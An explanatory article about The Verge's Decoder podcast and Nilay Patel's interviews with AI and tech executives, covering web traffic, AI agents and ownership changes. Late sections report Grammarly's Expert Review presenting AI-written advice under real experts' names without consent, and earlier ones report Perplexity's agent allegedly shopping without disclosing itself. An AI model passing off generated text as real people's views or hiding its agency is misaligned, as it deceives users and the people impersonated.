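# Nilay Patel's Decoder podcast and its interviews with AI leaders

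## What Decoder is and how its interviews work

*Decoder with Nilay Patel* is an interview podcast from The Verge, an American technology news site. Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, talks for about an hour most Mondays with someone who runs a company. Since 2023, many guests have been leaders of AI labs or of large technology companies adding AI to their products. Patel asks them what AI is doing to the web, whether its makers should pay for the work they use, whether the products earn back what they cost, and whether the technology is safe.

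AI is a large part of what the show covers, but not all of it. In the episode list of The Verge's *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, 13 of 25 consecutive entries from mid-2024 mention AI in the title or summary. The guests in those entries include Mike Krieger, then the new chief product officer of the AI company Anthropic, and the head of the travel company Booking, who also came to talk about holidays and regulation.

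### History and format

Patel earned a law degree from the University of Wisconsin in 2006. He decided to become a copyright lawyer in college, when the Recording Industry Association of America, the record labels' trade body, began suing young people for downloading music, he recalled in the show notes for a November 2026 episode (The Verge, 2026). His guest on that episode, Mitch Glazier, was a young lawyer at the association in those years and now fights AI companies on behalf of musicians. Patel joined the gadget site Engadget in 2008, left with several colleagues in 2011 to start The Verge, and became its editor-in-chief in July 2014.

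Decoder began in the autumn of 2020, with a trailer on 27 October. It took over the feed (the file that listening apps check for new episodes) of *Recode Decode*, Kara Swisher's interview show for the technology site Recode. The feed's address still contains "recodedecode". Because Decoder inherited this feed, some reference pages date it to July 2015, when Swisher's show started, and any episode total taken from the feed is suspect. The feed's 2024 entries also include an episode of *Land of the Giants*, a series from the culture site Vulture. A safer figure comes from *‘All chaos and panic’*, in which the show's senior producers, Cox and Statt (2025), counted nearly 100 episodes in 2025.

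In its first years, Decoder consisted mainly of interviews with executives. In February 2024, Patel announced a second weekly episode, on Thursdays, in which Verge reporters and outside experts would explain a subject in the news. These episodes are shorter, often 30 to 40 minutes, and in them Patel works through a problem with someone who has no company to defend. The April 2024 listing of The Verge's *Decoder with Nilay Patel* includes one on the law to ban TikTok, with the site's policy reporter Lauren Feiner, and another on the collapse of Vice Media.

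That listing also has transcript links for the long interviews with executives, but not for the explainers. By November 2026, the notes pointed to a full transcript for nearly every episode of either kind. The transcripts are the most useful thing about the show for anyone who wants to hold an executive to an answer, because evasions are easier to spot when reading than when listening.

Cox and Statt wrote that listeners' most common question in 2024 was why Decoder was not on YouTube. Its channel opened in October 2025. According to The Verge's *Decoder podcast with Nilay Patel*, the first episode there was a conversation with Oliver Kharraz, chief executive of the medical-booking company Zocdoc, recorded on stage at a conference in New York, and full-length interviews were to follow every Monday. The Thursday episodes were harder to film, and the producers were still working on filming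 them at the end of 2025. Subscribers to The Verge also got an ad-free audio feed in October 2025.

The schedule has since become looser. In November 2026, new episodes came out on Saturdays as well as Mondays and Thursdays, and two of the Saturday episodes were the second and third parts of a series on "AI in real life". The guests had also changed. Of the 11 episodes that The Verge released between 5 and 30 November, only one had a company's chief executive as its guest. In that episode, released on the 30th, Patel asked George Arison of the dating app Grindr questions that listeners had sent in. Guests on the other episodes included the governor of New Jersey, a security expert and a Harvard professor who studies supply chains.

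Decoder also runs mailbag episodes and essays. In a mailbag, the producers put listeners' questions and complaints to Patel. One ends each year, and others have appeared in between. Patel delivers the essays to camera. *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast* (Roush, 2026) reproduces a mailbag excerpt in which he said the essays are what he would have written as columns ten years earlier, before it became obvious that a written column no longer has much effect by itself. "In my heart, I'm still a writer," he said. His example was an essay on what he calls "software brain". He made time for it because he thought the excitement about AI rested on how well the systems write software, where a person can check whether the result works, and ignored how hard it is to check their output anywhere else. He added that this line was "getting a little blurry now". Because of the essays, regular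 listeners know Patel's views on AI before he interviews an AI executive, and the executives presumably do too.

Reliable audience figures for Decoder itself are not available. Lupa Systems (2026), which bought the podcast network that includes Decoder, put the network's monthly audience in the tens of millions, but that total covers nearly 50 shows.

### Who owns it

Vox Media owned both The Verge and the podcast network until 2026, when it broke itself up, leaving parts of Decoder on each side of the split.

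The first sale came in May. *James Murdoch vows ‘ambitious journalism and agenda-setting conversations’* (Noveck, 2026) reported that Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's holding company, had agreed to buy New York magazine, the Vox site and the Vox Media Podcast Network. These made up about half of Vox Media, and The New York Times put the price above $300 million. The Verge was among the brands not included in the sale. Within days, Patel was meeting investors to find it a new owner, according to a report from the newsletter Status cited in *The Verge’s Patel is seeking a buyer* (Roush, 2026).

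The buyer was Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter and had held a stake in Vox Media since 2023. *The Verge is sold to Penske Media* (Roush, 2026) dates the news to 18 June 2026. Penske bought all the remaining brands at once for an undisclosed sum. TheWrap's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* reported that Penske put them into a new subsidiary, PMX Global, under the former Vox Media president Ryan Pauley. The deal did not include the podcast network, according to Sounds Profitable's *The Podcast Discovery Playbook 2026*. Lupa completed its own purchase on 8 July.

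Judging by its credits, Decoder went with both the site and the network. The notes to the episode of 30 November 2026 still call it a production of The Verge and part of the Vox Media Podcast Network, so a Penske publication makes the programme and a Murdoch company's network carries it. Lupa's announcement named several of the network's shows, but not Decoder, and neither buyer has said publicly who holds the rights to it.

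The arrangement follows an existing division of work. Ray Chao, who runs the network, told Poynter (2022) that producers, hosts and sound engineers work within the editorial brands and make the shows, while a central team sells the advertising and handles marketing. The two departments are probably now separate companies linked by a contract. Patel and his producers, who make the interviews, remain on the editorial side.

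### The Decoder questions

Patel asks nearly every executive two questions, which listeners know as the Decoder questions: how is your company structured, and how do you make decisions? He asks because he thinks a company's structure reveals most of its problems.

If a company gives each product its own engineers and budget, each team can move fast, but two teams may build the same thing, and they will fight over whatever they have to share. If all the engineers instead report to one person and all the marketers to another, there is less duplication, but nobody below the chief executive is responsible for any single product. Once a guest has described the chart, an interviewer can guess where the conflicts are and ask about them. The interviewer can then use the question about decisions to check the guest's description, since an executive who describes independent divisions may go on to describe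 settling every dispute personally.

Asking every guest the same pair of questions also lets listeners compare successive leaders of the same company. Matt Garman took over Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in June 2024 and came on the show the following January for an episode about betting that business on AI. His predecessor, Adam Selipsky, had been a guest just over a year before. In The Verge's show notes for *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, Patel called this "terrific Decoder bait" because he loves hearing how new chief executives decide what to change and what to keep.

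At an AI laboratory, the first question, about the company's structure, covers who can overrule the chief executive and on whose behalf, as well as who reports to whom. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Patel and Hayden Field, The Verge's senior AI reporter, devoted an episode to whether the company could keep investing in safety while answering to shareholders, and how much its unusual governance structure mattered.

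The questions' one obvious weakness is that they are predictable. A guest who has heard a single episode can prepare a polished account of the organisation chart, so the first answer matters less than how Patel follows up on it.

Patel has had to answer the show's questions himself. In the year-end mailbag, which The Verge's *All chaos and panic* (2025) dates to 18 December 2025, he explained how he makes decisions and how his team approaches the questions. He has also written what he calls the Decoder book, *How to Get What You Want: An Instruction Manual for Ambitious People*, about being more effective in work and life. St. Martin's plans to publish it on 27 May 2027. The writer and video maker Hank Green, who had read an early draft, hosted a short episode in November 2026 to interview Patel about it.

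### The terms of an interview

On the 30 April 2026 episode, Patel explained the show's rules for guests. Guests do not see the questions in advance or control the topics, and they cannot approve or withdraw their answers afterwards. Decoder also does not sell integrated sponsorship, which is advertising worked into the programme's own content.

Each rule removes one way for a company's communications staff to shape the interview. They don't get the questions in advance, so they can script replies only to the two that everyone expects. Guests don't set the topics, so a company that offers its chief executive to promote a product has to accept that the conversation may turn to lawsuits or layoffs. Companies don't get to approve the transcript, so if a guest says something damaging, it stays in. Decoder does carry advertisements, which subscribers can pay to avoid, but Patel has ruled out letting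 an advertiser into the interview itself.

In the same episode he talked about tech-friendly podcasts and podcasts whose hosts are not journalists. An executive with something to announce can now choose among many such shows. A host from outside journalism breaks no professional rule by sharing questions beforehand or cutting an awkward passage, and a host who admires the industry may never think of the awkward question. These interviews can still be useful, because guests who feel safe sometimes talk more freely, and a sympathetic host may well be better at getting a patient account of how a product works. But listeners usually cannot tell what the host and guest agreed before the recording, whereas Decoder's terms are public.

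Patel has described Decoder as a game that a guest can win or lose, which partly explains why an executive would choose the harder show. An executive who handles an hour of unscripted questions well earns more credit with customers, employees and rivals than one who gets through an interview nobody could fail, and has a full transcript as proof. Amazon Web Services, at least, was willing to send a second chief executive about a year after the first. The same logic implies that people who expect to lose will tend to stay away, so the guests are not a fair sample of the industry's leaders.

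The rules also don't require guests to answer questions. They govern what a company can do before and after the recording, but during it a practised speaker can still talk around a question for several minutes. Listeners disagree about how well Patel handles this. Among the reviewers on the show's Apple page in April 2024, one praised him as "not hesitant to push on guests when needed". Another, who had listened since the launch and given up, called the interviews shallow and repetitive, and said that guests with a stake in the subject avoided the difficult questions and met little challenge. A third preferred the explainers. Three reviews can't show what listeners in general think, but the second reviewer's complaint is serious for an interview show, and readers can check it against the transcripts of the AI interviews.

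## 2023 and 2024: chatbots, search and the first questions about safety

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About ten weeks later Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced that OpenAI's technology would power its search engine, Bing. Patel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the company's campus a few hours after the announcement. Their 24-minute conversation, *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search* (2023), came out on 8 February. Patel spent much of the next two years asking other people the interview's main question.

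### Microsoft and the new Bing

A conventional search engine returns links to pages where the owners can show advertisements to visitors. The new Bing used other people's reporting to write out an answer. Patel asked what those people would get in return. Nadella replied that a search engine may use other people's pages only because it sends them readers. He regarded Bing's answers as the old list of links in another form, because they linked to their sources. Patel then asked why anyone would click through to The Verge's list of the best televisions for gaming if Bing had already named the ten best. Nadella thought people would want to know where the recommendations came from.

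Near the end, Patel asked whether Microsoft tracked the traffic it sent out. "100 percent," said Nadella, adding that Bing's crawlers, the programs that copy pages for a search engine, would lose access if the traffic stopped. The standard was clear, but only Microsoft had the figures to test it, and Nadella applied it only to search. He expected court cases to set precedents for other uses of online work, and the photo agency Getty was already suing companies that make image generators.

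Patel put Bing's revenue at about $11 billion a year, from a small share of the market. Nadella saw every user Bing gained as extra profit, whereas Google had to defend both its margins and all its users. He called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Two days later, Fortune ran a story about the remark, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023). Patel raised it with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose 2023 Decoder interview has "dancing with Microsoft" in its title. As Patel recalled in *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, Pichai answered that Nadella had said it so that people would run the quote.

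Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, appeared on Decoder twice in 2023. *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on AI copilots, disagreeing with OpenAI* (2023) came out on 23 May and was recorded before Scott's keynote at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. It covered Copilots, the AI assistants that Microsoft was adding to products from Office to the programmer's command line. Patel summed up the plan by saying that Microsoft thinks AI can help fill in any text box. *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI and art will coexist*, from the Code Conference later that year, covered competition with Google, the race to buy high-end chips and the future of art.

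### Hassabis and Obama on risk and regulation

Google responded to ChatGPT partly by merging its in-house AI team, Google Brain, with DeepMind, the lab it had bought in 2014. It put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of both. In The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (10 July 2023), Patel asked him whether ChatGPT had forced the merger. Hassabis agreed that the merger came after ChatGPT but called the effect indirect. He said several labs already had language models of roughly the same ability and were surprised by how much the public wanted one.

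Patel then asked how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, a term Hassabis used for a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Patel recalled that car executives had been telling him for five years that self-driving cars were five years away. Hassabis said he would not be surprised to see "something like AGI or AGI-like in the next decade". He also would not be surprised if progress stalled, because nobody knew whether larger versions of existing systems would be enough or whether new breakthroughs were needed.

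A shorter-term forecast by Hassabis has held up. He expected the chatbots of 2023 to seem trivial within a couple of years compared with assistants that could plan, remember and book a trip. Companies now sell AI agents that do such tasks, and agents became a main subject of the show from 2025. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was stepping down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

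Shortly before the interview, Hassabis had signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Patel asked how he could sign that and also race to win a market. Hassabis called it "a creative tension". He said the technology of 2023 and the next few years did not pose the danger, but researchers had to start early or they would be working on the problem just before it arrived. He most wanted better tests, so that a system that passed them would have known properties. He considered the existing proposals for such tests too theoretical to use.

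The hardest question was about enforcement. A government can forbid Google or Microsoft to run a certain model in their data centres, but a person could still run an open-source model on a MacBook, so Patel asked whether Hassabis would accept limits on what the laptop could do. Hassabis replied that open release speeds up research but also helps people who mean harm, that current systems were too weak for this to matter much, and that society would have to decide later. "I don't have any answers for you," he said. Hassabis had signed a warning about extinction and had a research programme. He also wanted international rules, but he did not know how likely they were and had no proposal for dealing with anyone who stayed outside them.

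Hassabis was more confident about labelling. Google was working on a watermark that a model would build into the images, audio and perhaps text it generated, and he thought a solution would come soon. Patel said Scott had told him much the same a few weeks earlier.

Patel's next major conversation about regulation was with Barack Obama. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 (Brookings, *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence*, 2023), and Patel interviewed Obama in Washington a few hours later. The Verge published the interview as *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet* on 7 November. In the accompanying notes, Patel explained that he had wanted to talk to Obama the constitutional law professor more than Obama the politician.

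In The Verge's video, Patel mainly asked what the country could learn from its failure to regulate social media. Lawmakers could at least have started from the old broadcasting rules for social media, but they had nothing comparable for AI. Obama described Biden's order as the beginning of a framework. He wanted the companies with the most advanced models to disclose their safety protocols and the tests they ran, and someone independent to verify the results. The companies had admitted to him that their testing might not be good enough yet. The risks he named included a new smallpox variant from somebody's basement and attacks on critical infrastructure.

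Obama and Hassabis both favored testing, but Hassabis thought the tests still had to be invented, while Obama wanted companies to show whatever tests they had. Patel asked whether large companies were requesting regulation to keep out competitors. Obama thought the suspicion was fair, but he also believed the executives he had met were sincere and had a commercial reason to be, since one disaster could ruin the business for all of them. He argued that good rules can help an industry, and gave the example of carmakers, who had warned that airbags would destroy their industry but then learned to install them more cheaply.

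Obama expected the work to take two to five years. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

On copyright, Patel suggested that lawsuits from authors and artists could stop AI. Obama, himself a best-selling author, expected people with legitimate claims to find ways to get paid, and thought the delay to language models would be "just a speed bump". He worried more about what would happen when AI could do a tenth of existing jobs better than people, and wondered how to raise the pay of nurses, teachers and others whose work it could not do. ChatGPT Is Eating the World brought the episode to readers who follow those lawsuits with *Pres. Obama talks AI copyright lawsuits with Nilay Patel on Decoder* (2023), and Vox republished it in another podcast feed as *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet*.

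### Google Zero

By then Patel was calling the problem he had raised with Nadella "Google Zero", meaning the point at which Google Search sends a website no visitors. The idea rests on an exchange that most of the web depends on, in which a site lets Google copy and index its pages for free and Google shows links that some people click. The site earns money from those visitors, usually through advertising, and spends some of it on new pages, which Google also indexes.

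Google needs a site's pages to write the summary at the top of its search results, but a reader who gets the answer there has less reason to visit the site. The site still pays to produce the pages but loses the income from those visits. If enough sites then stop publishing, Google has less material to summarise. In his introduction to The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search* (2024), Patel added that people hoping to game the system might fill the gap with AI-written spam, and asked what the bots would summarise then.

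Patel told Pichai that the idea came from his own "paranoia". Every large source of visitors to The Verge had grown and later declined, and Google was the last one left for almost every site. He also thought the fair use argument for letting search engines copy whole sites had always relied on the visitors they sent back. Fair use is the American legal rule that permits some copying of protected work without payment.

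### The May 2024 Pichai interview

In May 2024 Google announced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. It planned to bring them to everyone in the United States within about a week and to more than a billion people by the end of the year. A publishers' trade group, the News/Media Alliance, called the change "catastrophic to our traffic". Patel interviewed Pichai the day after the announcement, and *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search* (Culpepper, 2024) listed the interview for Nieman Lab's readers on 20 May.

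Pichai denied that the web was in decline. He told The Verge that people had declared it dead in 2010, and had worried again when readers moved to phones and when Google began to show short direct answers in 2014. He said Google had increased the traffic it sent to the web over the past decade. He also said that people liked AI Overviews and used them as a starting point for further reading, and that links inside an Overview had a higher click-through rate than links outside one.

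The last of these claims is weaker than it sounds, because it compares two positions on a page, while a site owner needs to know the total number of clicks from all positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 searches used to send 50 people to websites. After Google adds a summary, 20 people click a link inside it and 10 click a link below it. The links in the summary get twice as many clicks as the links below, but total visits to websites have fallen from 50 to 30.

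Patel's own evidence was also flawed. He named HouseFresh, a site about air purifiers, and Retro Dodo, a site about games, whose owners said that their Google traffic had gone to zero and that their businesses were doomed. Pichai answered that a restaurant with fewer customers can't conclude that people have stopped eating, since a better one may have opened next door. He did not mention that both sites had lost their readers before most Americans had seen an AI Overview, which makes a change in Google's rankings a likelier cause than the summaries. The two cases show how much a small site depends on Google's decisions, but they are weak evidence of how Overviews affect traffic.

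Patel asked whether Google would publish data to support the claim about clicks, since it had the figures that could settle the argument. Pichai said that Google would "pay a price" if site owners stopped getting value from it, and so had the right incentives. Patel then made a narrower request. Search Console, the tool that shows site owners their Google traffic, did not separate clicks from AI Overviews from clicks on ordinary links, and he asked Pichai to commit to separating them. Pichai called it a good question for the Search team and said that the more Google spells out, the more people design their pages to suit, which is a reasonable worry about ranking rules, though Patel had asked for a count of clicks.

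Patel also handed Pichai his phone to show him a Bloomberg journalist's search for a JetBlue lounge at San Francisco airport. The text of the AI Overview was almost identical to a sentence on the site it came from. Pichai sighed, according to the transcript, and said that among billions of queries anyone could find one that Google should have handled better. He said the summary clearly added something in many cases.

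Patel also asked Pichai how he had felt about news reports that OpenAI had used videos from YouTube, which Google owns, to train its video generator, Sora. Pichai said that YouTube had terms and conditions and that he expected people to abide by them. Patel replied that most people who put work online have no terms and no licensing team, and asked whether Pichai understood why they might feel the same way about AI companies. "Absolutely," Pichai said. He was vaguer about what they would get in return, though he believed that the platforms that treated creators best would win in the end. Google thought fair use covered some AI training, and would seek deals where material had "dedicated incremental value" for its models. That gave some hope to publishers with large archives, but offered little to small sites such as an air-purifier blog.

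The two Google interviews differ on accuracy. In July 2023 Hassabis saw no theoretical reason why language models could not become extremely reliable within a few years. Ten months later Pichai called hallucination, the tendency of these models to invent things, "still an unsolved problem" and in some ways "an inherent feature", because it also made them creative. He expected Search to help by tying the models to real web pages, which increased Google's need for those pages.

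Patel said he had never seen Pichai so fired up. He also admitted to missing a question because he thought Pichai's repeated mentions of "other players" meant OpenAI. He realised only afterwards that Pichai must also have meant Meta, which had openly stopped trying to send readers to websites. Pichai has kept coming back to the show, and PPC Land (2026) reported that Google Zero was again among the topics in May 2026.

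### Suleyman on AGI and the open web

In December 2024, Patel remarked to Mustafa Suleyman that people had called AI an existential risk a couple of years earlier, and now they talked about shipping products and making some money. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had joined Microsoft that year to run its consumer AI division. He denied that progress was slowing and expected the next models to bring gains as large as before, but at longer intervals.

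Patel opened with a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI was achievable on current hardware. Suleyman did not think it possible on GB200s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time, but found it plausible "in the next two to five generations". He counted 18 to 24 months to a generation, which gives a range of three to ten years, or roughly the end of 2027 to the end of 2034. He also said five to seven years, then added that any categorical statement felt ungrounded. Reports of this answer gave different figures. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* gave the seven-year figure, while The Verge's *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes* gave "as long as 10 years".

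Part of the disagreement was over what AGI meant. Suleyman used the term for a general-purpose system that could learn to perform well in all the settings in which people learn, including physical work. He distinguished this from superintelligence and from the singularity, in which a system repeatedly improves itself and rapidly becomes far more intelligent than humans. Patel called this "another kind of redefinition". The definition also mattered financially. According to press reports, OpenAI could leave its contract with Microsoft once it reached AGI, which, as Patel noted, gave Altman a reason to set a low threshold for it. By the same reasoning, Microsoft had an interest in a high threshold.

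Suleyman said then that he cared more about useful AI companions than "the theoretical super intelligence quest", and that Microsoft would leave the largest training runs to OpenAI. Both positions changed within a year. Notes from Movistar Plus+ (2025) on a later Bloomberg interview with him list a Microsoft essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, and a November report that the company was pursuing superintelligence after revising its ties with OpenAI.

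Bing had grown 18 per cent in the latest quarter, faster than Google, but Suleyman agreed with Patel that the investment in AI had not paid off yet. They also discussed what Patel had begun to call the DoorDash problem, which concerns what happens to a service when its customers send an AI agent instead of visiting it themselves.

Patel then read back Suleyman's remark from that June that content on the open web had been "freeware" since the 1990s, which anyone could copy and reuse. Suleyman said he had been describing how people had seen it until then, but he defended the principle that anyone may read a public page to learn from it, and said that an AI is a tool that helps people do so. Patel objected that a page can be public and still under copyright. Suleyman granted the distinction and said that Microsoft paid publishers directly for some paywalled articles in its news products.

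Nadella had made a different argument in February 2023, when he said that a search engine is entitled to use a page because it sends readers there. But if an AI system may learn from a page just as a person may, its maker owes the page's owner neither readers nor money.

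## 2025 to May 2026: AI agents, web traffic and the use of people's work

Unlike Suleyman, Pichai still accepted that a search engine owes websites something for using their pages. Patel questioned him about this again in May 2025 and May 2026, both times just after I/O, Google's developer conference. In 2025 Pichai insisted that Google was sending the web more traffic. A year later, he declined to argue with a publisher that was planning for no traffic from Google.

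### Pichai on traffic, a year apart

At the 2025 conference, Google opened AI Mode to all its American users. AI Mode builds a results page for each search, sometimes with interactive charts. Google planned to move AI Mode's features into ordinary search over time. The News/Media Alliance, whose members include the company that then owned The Verge, said Google was taking publishers' work by force and giving nothing back, and called this "the definition of theft".

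In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the next AI platform shift*, Patel read Pichai the statement. Pichai answered that AI Mode would show its sources and that no other company sent the web as much traffic. Patel asked why publishers were so angry if their traffic was rising. Pichai said that Google was sending people to a wider range of sites, so "someone may individually see less". His claim and the publishers' complaint could both be true, because total traffic can grow while the alliance's members lose readers.

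Pichai also said that the number of web pages Google could find had risen by 45 per cent in two years. But unless visits grew as fast, the average page received fewer visits. Patel asked how many of the new pages AI had written. Pichai replied that AI-written pages did not explain the trend, but gave no figure. Patel then asked for public data on clicks, as he had in 2024, and Pichai again described Google's internal measurements. He said that people who did click through were spending longer on the sites they reached.

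Patel told Pichai that if he and his co-founders were starting The Verge now, they would open a TikTok channel and "definitely not start a website". Pichai doubted it. He thought AI would soon let a video channel add a good website with about 2 per cent more effort.

By May 2026 Patel had a stronger example than the two small sites he had named in 2024. PPC Land reported that Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, had just said his teams now plan as though search traffic were zero. The company's forecasts had been too optimistic three years in a row. Pichai said that publishers understood their businesses better than he did and that he was in no position to tell them how to plan. He did not say Lynch was wrong, but he argued that publishers now got readers from many more sources than a decade earlier. He also argued that fewer people were clicking a result and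 coming straight back to Google, so the remaining clicks were worth more.

The reported losses of clicks are large, though better clicks could make up for some of them. PPC Land cited two studies by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. In April 2025 Ahrefs found 34.5 per cent fewer clicks on ordinary results when an AI Overview was present, and in February 2026 it put the reduction at 58 per cent. With a 58 per cent reduction, Google would need well over twice as many of those searches to send out the same number of visitors. The figures are correlations, and Overviews may appear more often on questions that a short answer settles anyway, so the figures don't show how much traffic any one site lost.

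Pichai's promises to the web also changed. In 2025 he said that Google would still be sending "a lot of traffic out to the web" in five years. In 2026 he committed to reflecting high-quality work in Google's products, which Google could do without sending any readers to the publisher. Patel asked whether people who post videos on YouTube should be able to keep them out of AI training. Pichai answered indirectly, pointing to Google's existing opt-out, Google-Extended, and to continuing talks with publishers.

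Patel again showed Pichai a search on his phone, this time for "best Chromebook", a query he had followed for years. An AI Overview at the top confidently recommended one laptop. Advertisements appeared below it, then a Reddit discussion with a different answer, then a news publication with a third. A confident answer at the top gives readers less reason to scroll down and see that the sources disagree. Pichai said the result was "probably more opinionated than it should be", though he wondered whether Google had tailored it to Patel. In 2024, when Patel showed him an Overview that nearly copied its source, Pichai had said that anyone could find one bad result among billions. This time he accepted that the result was at fault, but he conceded nothing about search in general.

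Pichai's answers about the future of AI became more urgent. In 2025 he named robotics when asked what would mark the next phase. At the 2026 conference Hassabis said that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and Patel asked Pichai what that meant. Pichai said he shared Hassabis's definition of AGI and that existing systems were getting close to it, but he would not name a year. He said that in three years it would not matter whether anyone called the systems AGI, because they would be very powerful and people had to prepare for them.

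### The DoorDash problem

An AI agent can cut a company off from its customers even when it brings the company a sale. In a made-up example, someone opens a delivery app and orders a $30 dinner. The delivery company keeps $9 in commission and fees and spends $8 on the courier, the payment and customer support, which leaves $1. A restaurant has also paid $1.50 to appear first on the screen, and the app suggests a dessert that earns another $1, so the company makes $3.50. It may also sell the customer a monthly membership, which gives them a reason to open the app again next week.

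Now the customer tells an agent to order the same dinner. The agent doesn't look at the advertisement or add a dessert, so the company makes only $1 again. The agent also compares prices, finds a rival that charges 50 cents less, and will order there unless the company matches the price. If it does, the company makes 50 cents and still has to find a courier. The customer may not know which company delivered the food.

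If enough delivery companies fail this way, agents will have nobody to order from. In The Verge's 20 November 2025 episode, *The DoorDash Problem*, Patel said that turning services into databases for agents might kill the services, and asked what the agents would do then. Google Zero has the same problem, since Google needs pages from publishers that its summaries may put out of business.

That May, Patel suggested to Pichai that agents would turn the web into a series of databases. Pichai replied that the web already was a series of databases, with an interface on top for people. He compared agents to takeaway orders, which a restaurant may accept or refuse, and to credit cards, which shops accept despite the fees because they bring in more sales. He could imagine 20 arrangements, including one in which customers pay a subscription for an agent and its maker shares the money with the services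 it uses. He agreed with Patel that the problem would slow agents down.

A year later Google had an agent product, Gemini Spark, which keeps working after its user closes the computer. PPC Land reported that it connects to outside services including OpenTable, for restaurant bookings, and Instacart, for grocery delivery. Google was also proposing WebMCP, a standard that would let agents call a website's functions directly instead of interpreting pictures of its pages. Pichai now thought that the basic parts of an agent, the abilities to reason, use tools and write code, were nearly all in place. It was still unclear what the services would earn.

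Most of the service company executives Patel asked about this were calm, since their companies had drivers, doctors or tradespeople that an AI company would struggle to recruit. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, gave the most specific answer when Patel asked what he would charge an agent's maker. "Initially, I charge you zero," he said. Uber would first check that the service worked, then measure whether the agent brought in new customers or took over existing ones. For new customers, Uber would pay the agent's maker a share, perhaps 5, 10 or 20 per cent. If the agent only took over existing customers, he would charge "a lot of money".

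The plan depends on Uber still being able to refuse the agent when they negotiate. During a free trial, customers may get used to asking the agent and stop opening Uber's app, so Uber would lose them if it then refused. Publishers let Google copy their pages on similar terms and found it hard to leave. Khosrowshahi himself said that precedents are dangerous. Uber's position is stronger than the publishers', because an agent can't replace a car ride the way Google can replace an article with a summary.

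Patel had predicted that some company would try to block agents, and was surprised that Amazon went first. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity on 4 November over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon alleged that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when the agent was shopping. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user. It wrote that "software is becoming labor", and Patel said he had no idea how to feel about that.

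He thought Amazon had more to lose than the smaller companies. It had taken $17.7 billion in advertising revenue in its latest quarter, and agents ignore advertisements. Few people care who sells them a USB cable, whereas a traveller may care which company sends the car. Amazon was also testing its own agent, Buy For Me, which makes purchases on other companies' websites, so it evidently did not object to agents in general.

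### Expert Review

Shishir Mehrotra runs Superhuman, which was called Grammarly until October 2025 and still sells the Grammarly writing assistant. He used to be YouTube's chief product officer and sits on Spotify's board. Patel had booked him about a month ahead for a broad conversation about AI and creative work. Before they recorded it, reporters discovered that Grammarly was selling AI-written advice under the names of real people, including Patel.

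The feature, Expert Review, had launched in August 2025 for customers who paid $12 a month. Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how it worked. The software showed the user a message that it was "finding experts to review your piece", then named some. It put an expert's name and a short comment, such as "Sharpen the opening", beside a passage of the user's text. A click brought up a longer suggestion, with a note that the named person had "inspired" it, and another click inserted an example into the text. According to Mehrotra, the software prompted an ordinary language model to name the people who would be most useful on a given draft, then to write feedback based on their best-known work.

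Grammarly's experts included Stephen King and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* also names the psychologist Steven Pinker and lesser-known academics. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Newton describes trying the feature on a colleague's draft. An imitation of the investigative reporter John Carreyrou advised opening with sensory detail, such as "chalk dust in the air". Newton thought the advice acceptable but bland, and saw no reason to put Carreyrou's name on it except to borrow his authority.

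Superhuman first offered to remove anyone who asked by email. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, learned from Newton's column that Grammarly was using her name and filed a lawsuit on 11 March 2026. She sued under New York and California laws that forbid companies from using a person's name commercially without permission. She proposed a class action for everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without consent, and estimated that this included at least hundreds of people. Superhuman withdrew the feature the same week.

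The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed only the filing of the suit.

### The Mehrotra interview

Mehrotra still appeared on the show, in an episode The Verge released on 23 March 2026 as *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*. Patel began with the usual Decoder questions, including the one about decisions, and Mehrotra described how he collects opinions in a way that avoids groupthink. Patel then asked how many of the company's 1,500 people had decided to launch Expert Review. Mehrotra, who had not spent any time on the feature until people complained, said it was probably a product manager and a couple of engineers. Patel asked whether it had ever come up that using people's names without permission would make them angry. Mehrotra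 answered by explaining what the team had hoped to achieve.

Mehrotra apologised, and said that the feature was bad for experts and users alike and that few people had used it. When Patel said that Superhuman had dropped it only after the lawsuit, Mehrotra replied that the company had announced its removal "well before there was a lawsuit". The announcement can't have come long before the lawsuit. Newton's column of 9 March quoted a company statement that the goal was to improve Expert Review, and Angwin sued two days later. The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* reported both the withdrawal and the lawsuit as news of the same day.

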